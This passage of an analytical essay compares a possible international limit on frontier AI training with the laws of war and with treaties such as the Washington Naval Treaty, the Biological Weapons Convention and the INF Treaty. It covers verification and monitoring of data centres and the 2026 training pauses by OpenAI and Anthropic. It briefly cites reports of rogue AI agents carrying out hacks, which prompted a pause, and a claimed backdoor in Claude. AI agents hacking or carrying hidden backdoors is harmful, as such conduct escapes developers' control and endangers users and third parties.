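In August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had held back some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

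Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. As an earlier precaution, in April it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair.

Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. Their pauses are evidence that danger to a developer can produce restraint without a treaty or a threat of retaliation. More ordinary self-interest may also have helped, because both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and had reputations to protect.

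But the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of the month. A developer can give up a few weeks without losing its competitive position, so these decisions are weak evidence of whether it would accept a limit lasting years. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

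The pauses also did little to build trust while they were under way. A pause that sets a company back can show a rival that the company is serious about safety only if the rival knows about it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own.

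### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened when it gave up the promise. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Kaplan as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

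Anthropic kept a commitment to delay under certain conditions, though press reports tended to describe the policy change as dropping a pledge. According to the policy's appendix, the conditions apply to models that could greatly accelerate research.

| Anthropic's position | What the February policy promised |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
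| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The second and third rows resemble an assurance game, since Anthropic would hold back if the others did and keep going if they did not. The first row is a stronger commitment, because a developer that is clearly ahead would wait without asking anyone else to. The developer gives up the least by waiting when its lead is large, and the commitment ends when competitors catch up.

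The appendix requires much more trust than the one-third probability in the example. Anthropic must have "strong evidence" about all competitors with such models, so a single careless one would release it from the second commitment. Even the one-third threshold is hard to meet with many competitors. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 33%, slightly below the threshold. Anthropic also warned that it would often lack the information to know which situation applied. It has since revised the policy and lists version 3.3 as taking effect in May.

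The February policy and the August pauses are compatible. A company that fears its own systems may stop risky work for a few weeks to fix them, and still refuse to promise an open-ended halt that its competitors could exploit. Anthropic's willingness to accept the longer kind of restraint appears to depend as much on its beliefs about its competitors as on its beliefs about AI.

### The advantages of peacetime

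Enemies at war can negotiate, but with difficulty. British and German delegates met at The Hague in 1917 to discuss prisoners while their armies fought. American and Chinese officials can meet openly, bring technical experts and arrange further talks. They could also try out inspections before any limit took effect. Armies often have little time to test arrangements for prisoners, because they take the first ones within days of a war's outbreak.

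The two countries also have no daily deaths to avenge. Morrow found more violations in wars with heavier casualties, and a soldier who has seen friends killed after surrendering may take revenge whatever his government orders. An engineer whose company loses a few months to a rival has no comparable reason for hatred. A leader could also respond mildly to a violation without having to explain that decision to bereaved families.

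Distrust can still grow without bloodshed. Xiao described several hostile steps during 2026, including American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. In an assurance game, such steps do harm even if they are unrelated to a limit on AI, because they make each side less confident that the other would keep to it.

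Open communication does not guarantee a useful conversation either. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Peace also makes it easier to put off a decision. An army that has captured enemy soldiers must decide at once how to treat them, but governments can leave AI development unrestricted for as long as they like. After Geneva, the United States and China went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

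## Whether peacetime arms control is the closer comparison

The laws of war mostly limit what armies do once fighting has begun. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let states make and store it, so Britain and Germany could both hold large stocks during the Second World War. An agreement on frontier AI would limit what rivals build beforehand, as arms control treaties do.

A state that kept the Geneva Protocol still had its gas and could answer a violation quickly, whereas one that agrees not to build something has no stock to retaliate with and can only start building after the violator has a lead. Arms control has no police force either, and states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce it, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The mechanism is therefore the same as in war, but the response is slower.

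### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

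The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies and journalists could watch. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a British Admiralty paper that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns.

Smaller excesses were harder to detect. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had been in service for almost five years when she put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, and the British found that she was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

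The larger problem was the building that the treaty allowed. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies began building cruisers up to the size limit. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. In 1930, eight years after the original treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed to cap their heavy cruisers at 18, 15 and 12 respectively. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. Coe and Vaynman still credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

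A cap on training computation would similarly push developers towards whatever it did not restrict, such as better algorithms or letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. These could replace a forbidden training run more fully than a heavy cruiser could replace a battleship.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes it as relying on its members' commitments and on information they share voluntarily. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

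The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, expanded its weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter publicly the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

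Britain and the United States responded mildly. They confronted the Soviet leadership privately in 1990, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1992 they agreed with Russia on visits to one another's sites. The visits lapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. Neither Western country resumed making biological weapons. Both had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, so retaliating in kind would have gained them nothing.

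In this case, a very large workforce kept the secret for well over a decade, which should worry anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project quickly. But Soviet citizens had far less freedom to speak or travel than an engineer in California does, so the case is better evidence about closed societies than about open ones.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited declared bases at short notice and watched the gates of one missile factory in each country around the clock.

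Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified from the start. Russia probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and began testing it late in that decade, according to US intelligence findings quoted in Conservative Daily News' *DNI Coats*. The INF Treaty is therefore not evidence that intrusive inspection fails, because the inspections had already ended. But inspectors might have missed the missile anyway, since the factory they had monitored did not make it.

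The INF Treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and Russia took advantage of this exception. Coats explained in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. An AI developer could similarly split a forbidden training run into parts that each stay under the limit.

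The United States first raised the suspected INF Treaty violation privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. The public report gave neither the type of missile nor the date of the violation (Federation of American Scientists, *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*), so outsiders had to guess which missile was involved. An American official identified the missile as the 9M729 only in November 2017, and Russia again denied any violation (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). Russia had its own complaints, including one about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

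The American response grew slowly. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Congress was preparing to authorise sanctions on Russian officials and $58 million for research on a similar missile. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and 16 days later tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), the violation was probably not the main reason for leaving. American officials also wanted missiles to match those of China, which had never joined the treaty. Russia has since dropped its moratorium on deploying such missiles, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* describes both countries as adding to their arsenals.

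The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The six-year gap between the first complaint and withdrawal is consistent with this. But the United States also had to protect its intelligence sources and win the support of its European allies, and a government that discovered a secret training run would have to do both too.

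### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states so often refuse to let inspectors verify an agreement to arm less. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often get the same result more cheaply by agreeing to limit it. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will secretly violate the agreement, but inspections can remove that fear and cost very little compared with an arms race.

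Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter violations, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

In their model one state might arm and the other watches it. Let s be the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and m the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B is what the two sides save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, G is how much better off a successful violator is than one that gets caught, and e is the expense of trying. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

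**δ[s + m(1 − s)]B ≥ δsG − e**

The left-hand side is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a violator loses it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from arming, minus the expense.

For example, suppose peace is worth 10 in total, and a conflict would leave the watching state with 5 and its rival with 3, so B is 2. Successful arming would raise the rival's share from 3 to 9, so G is 6. With δ at 0.9 and e at 0.1, monitoring must catch at least 43% of attempts per round if arming has a 20% chance of success, and at least 78% if the chance is 30%.

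Spies and satellites may not monitor closely enough, and using inspectors brings in the second requirement, a limit on what the watching state learns. In the slower case, the deal collapses if the inspectors' discoveries raise the value of a conflict to the watching state from 5 to more than about 5.9. In the faster case, the limit is about 5.3. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs closer monitoring and leaves less room for leaks, which would make AI agreements harder to sustain if progress keeps accelerating.

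Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example. To confirm that Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. This misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003. A country that kept inspectors out of a data centre might likewise be hiding something other than a violation.

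The same reasoning explains why the powers limited battleships in 1922 but not aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on them, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared its defences were.

The INF Treaty is the main case in which the trade-off eased. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty instead provided for monitoring at one factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

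This supports the theory, but Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds of talks. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The secrets in the factories had presumably changed much less. If new leaders can reassess the risk so quickly, the trade-off may be partly a result of politics. In her later book, Vaynman similarly argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

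### Data centres and model secrets

An AI data centre holds both military and commercial secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could then learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do work for the armed forces or intelligence services.

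Inspecting AI developers also creates a risk of theft that missile treaties did not have to address. An inspector could not carry a missile out of a factory, but one who copied a model's weights would leave with what the agreement was meant to limit.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for cooperation. Missiles in silos are easy to tell apart from civilian technology, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Their later chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems are often identical and used throughout the economy. They propose that leading states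 and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. That might make military AI easier to regulate, but it would not slow frontier AI development.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) replies that an attempt to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work, and that the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded, so inspectors could watch it without watching everything else. This is reasonable for a few enormous training runs, but less convincing for the companies themselves, which use the same chips and staff to improve their products and to develop more powerful successors.

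Monitoring could confirm compliance without revealing anything else, as the INF sensor roughly did. Cryptographers can already prove some statements about a computation without disclosing the data behind it. Shih and colleagues look for ways to turn broad safety goals into "concrete, checkable claims", drawing on lessons from past cooperation.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that such methods could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, if governments prepared early enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years of serious effort.

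Daley agrees that these methods would help but doubts that they would solve the problem. A single report that a site stayed under its limit reveals little, but hundreds of them, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might show how often a company runs experiments and when its next model is due. A rival could also store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, which falls far short of protecting a whole agreement against a hostile intelligence service.

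He also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears leaks releases less data. Its rival then becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more fearful.

How much doubt a government should accept is a political judgment that better technology can't replace. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, thinks politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification throughout its history and expects the same for AI.

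### How the cases compare

| | Speed of notice | Clarity of the line | Size of the gain | Available response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laws of war** | Often hours, but years for hidden killings | Clear for gas, less so for acts by individual soldiers | Usually brief if the victim can adapt | The same act in return, often quickly |
| **Naval treaty, 1922** | Early in construction for a battleship, years for a little extra tonnage | Clear numbers, with cruisers left uncapped | Small and slow to arrive | Build more ships |
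| **Biological weapons, 1972** | 4 years for a strong clue, 14 for firm evidence | Clear ban, but permitted research looks similar | Unknown, as no war tested it | Private protest and agreed visits |
| **INF Treaty, 1987** | About 5 years from the first tests | Clear ranges, with an exception for some tests | Modest, since ships and aircraft could carry similar missiles | Sanctions, research, then withdrawal |
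| **Limit on AI training** | Perhaps days or weeks at monitored sites, unknown for hidden ones | A clear number that soon becomes outdated | Possibly lasting and growing | Resume from behind, or withhold chips and trade |

In the first two columns, AI looks more like arms control than war, because each side has to look for the other's violations and much of the argument is about what the numbers cover. Arms control is also the better guide to how a side responds to a violation, since the response comes through legislatures and budgets and may take years.

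Peacetime arms control is a poor guide to how quickly the parties to an AI agreement would need to respond to a violation. A hidden missile matters mainly if war breaks out, so the United States could spend six years arguing about Russia's 9M729 missile with little harm. But a frontier model can start earning money and speeding up research as soon as it works. Britain took five months to reply in kind in the gas war, which is closer to the pace an AI agreement would require.

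### The danger of choosing cases

Supporters of an AI agreement can cite the 2,692 destroyed missiles, while opponents can cite Biopreparat. Both sides already choose favorable cases. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), amodo credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear development. An article for the National Institute for Public Policy argues against AI arms control by citing Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The three treaties above are no fairer a sample, because each was chosen to illustrate a different problem, so they cannot show how often arms control works.

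In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the monitoring provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. The INF Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues thought political conditions explained better than danger did. The strictest treaties were mostly between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and ability to insist on inspections, whereas the United States and China are less evenly matched in AI.

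Strict monitoring did not guarantee that a treaty would last either. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had the second-highest score. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, which Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17 but has kept military bases off the continent since 1961, probably because few governments want one there.

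Even the full set of 31 agreements excludes negotiations that failed, and Coe and Vaynman consider failure the normal outcome. The record also includes only the violations that somebody discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected, people might have cited the Biological Weapons Convention for several more years as proof that states will keep a ban without inspectors.
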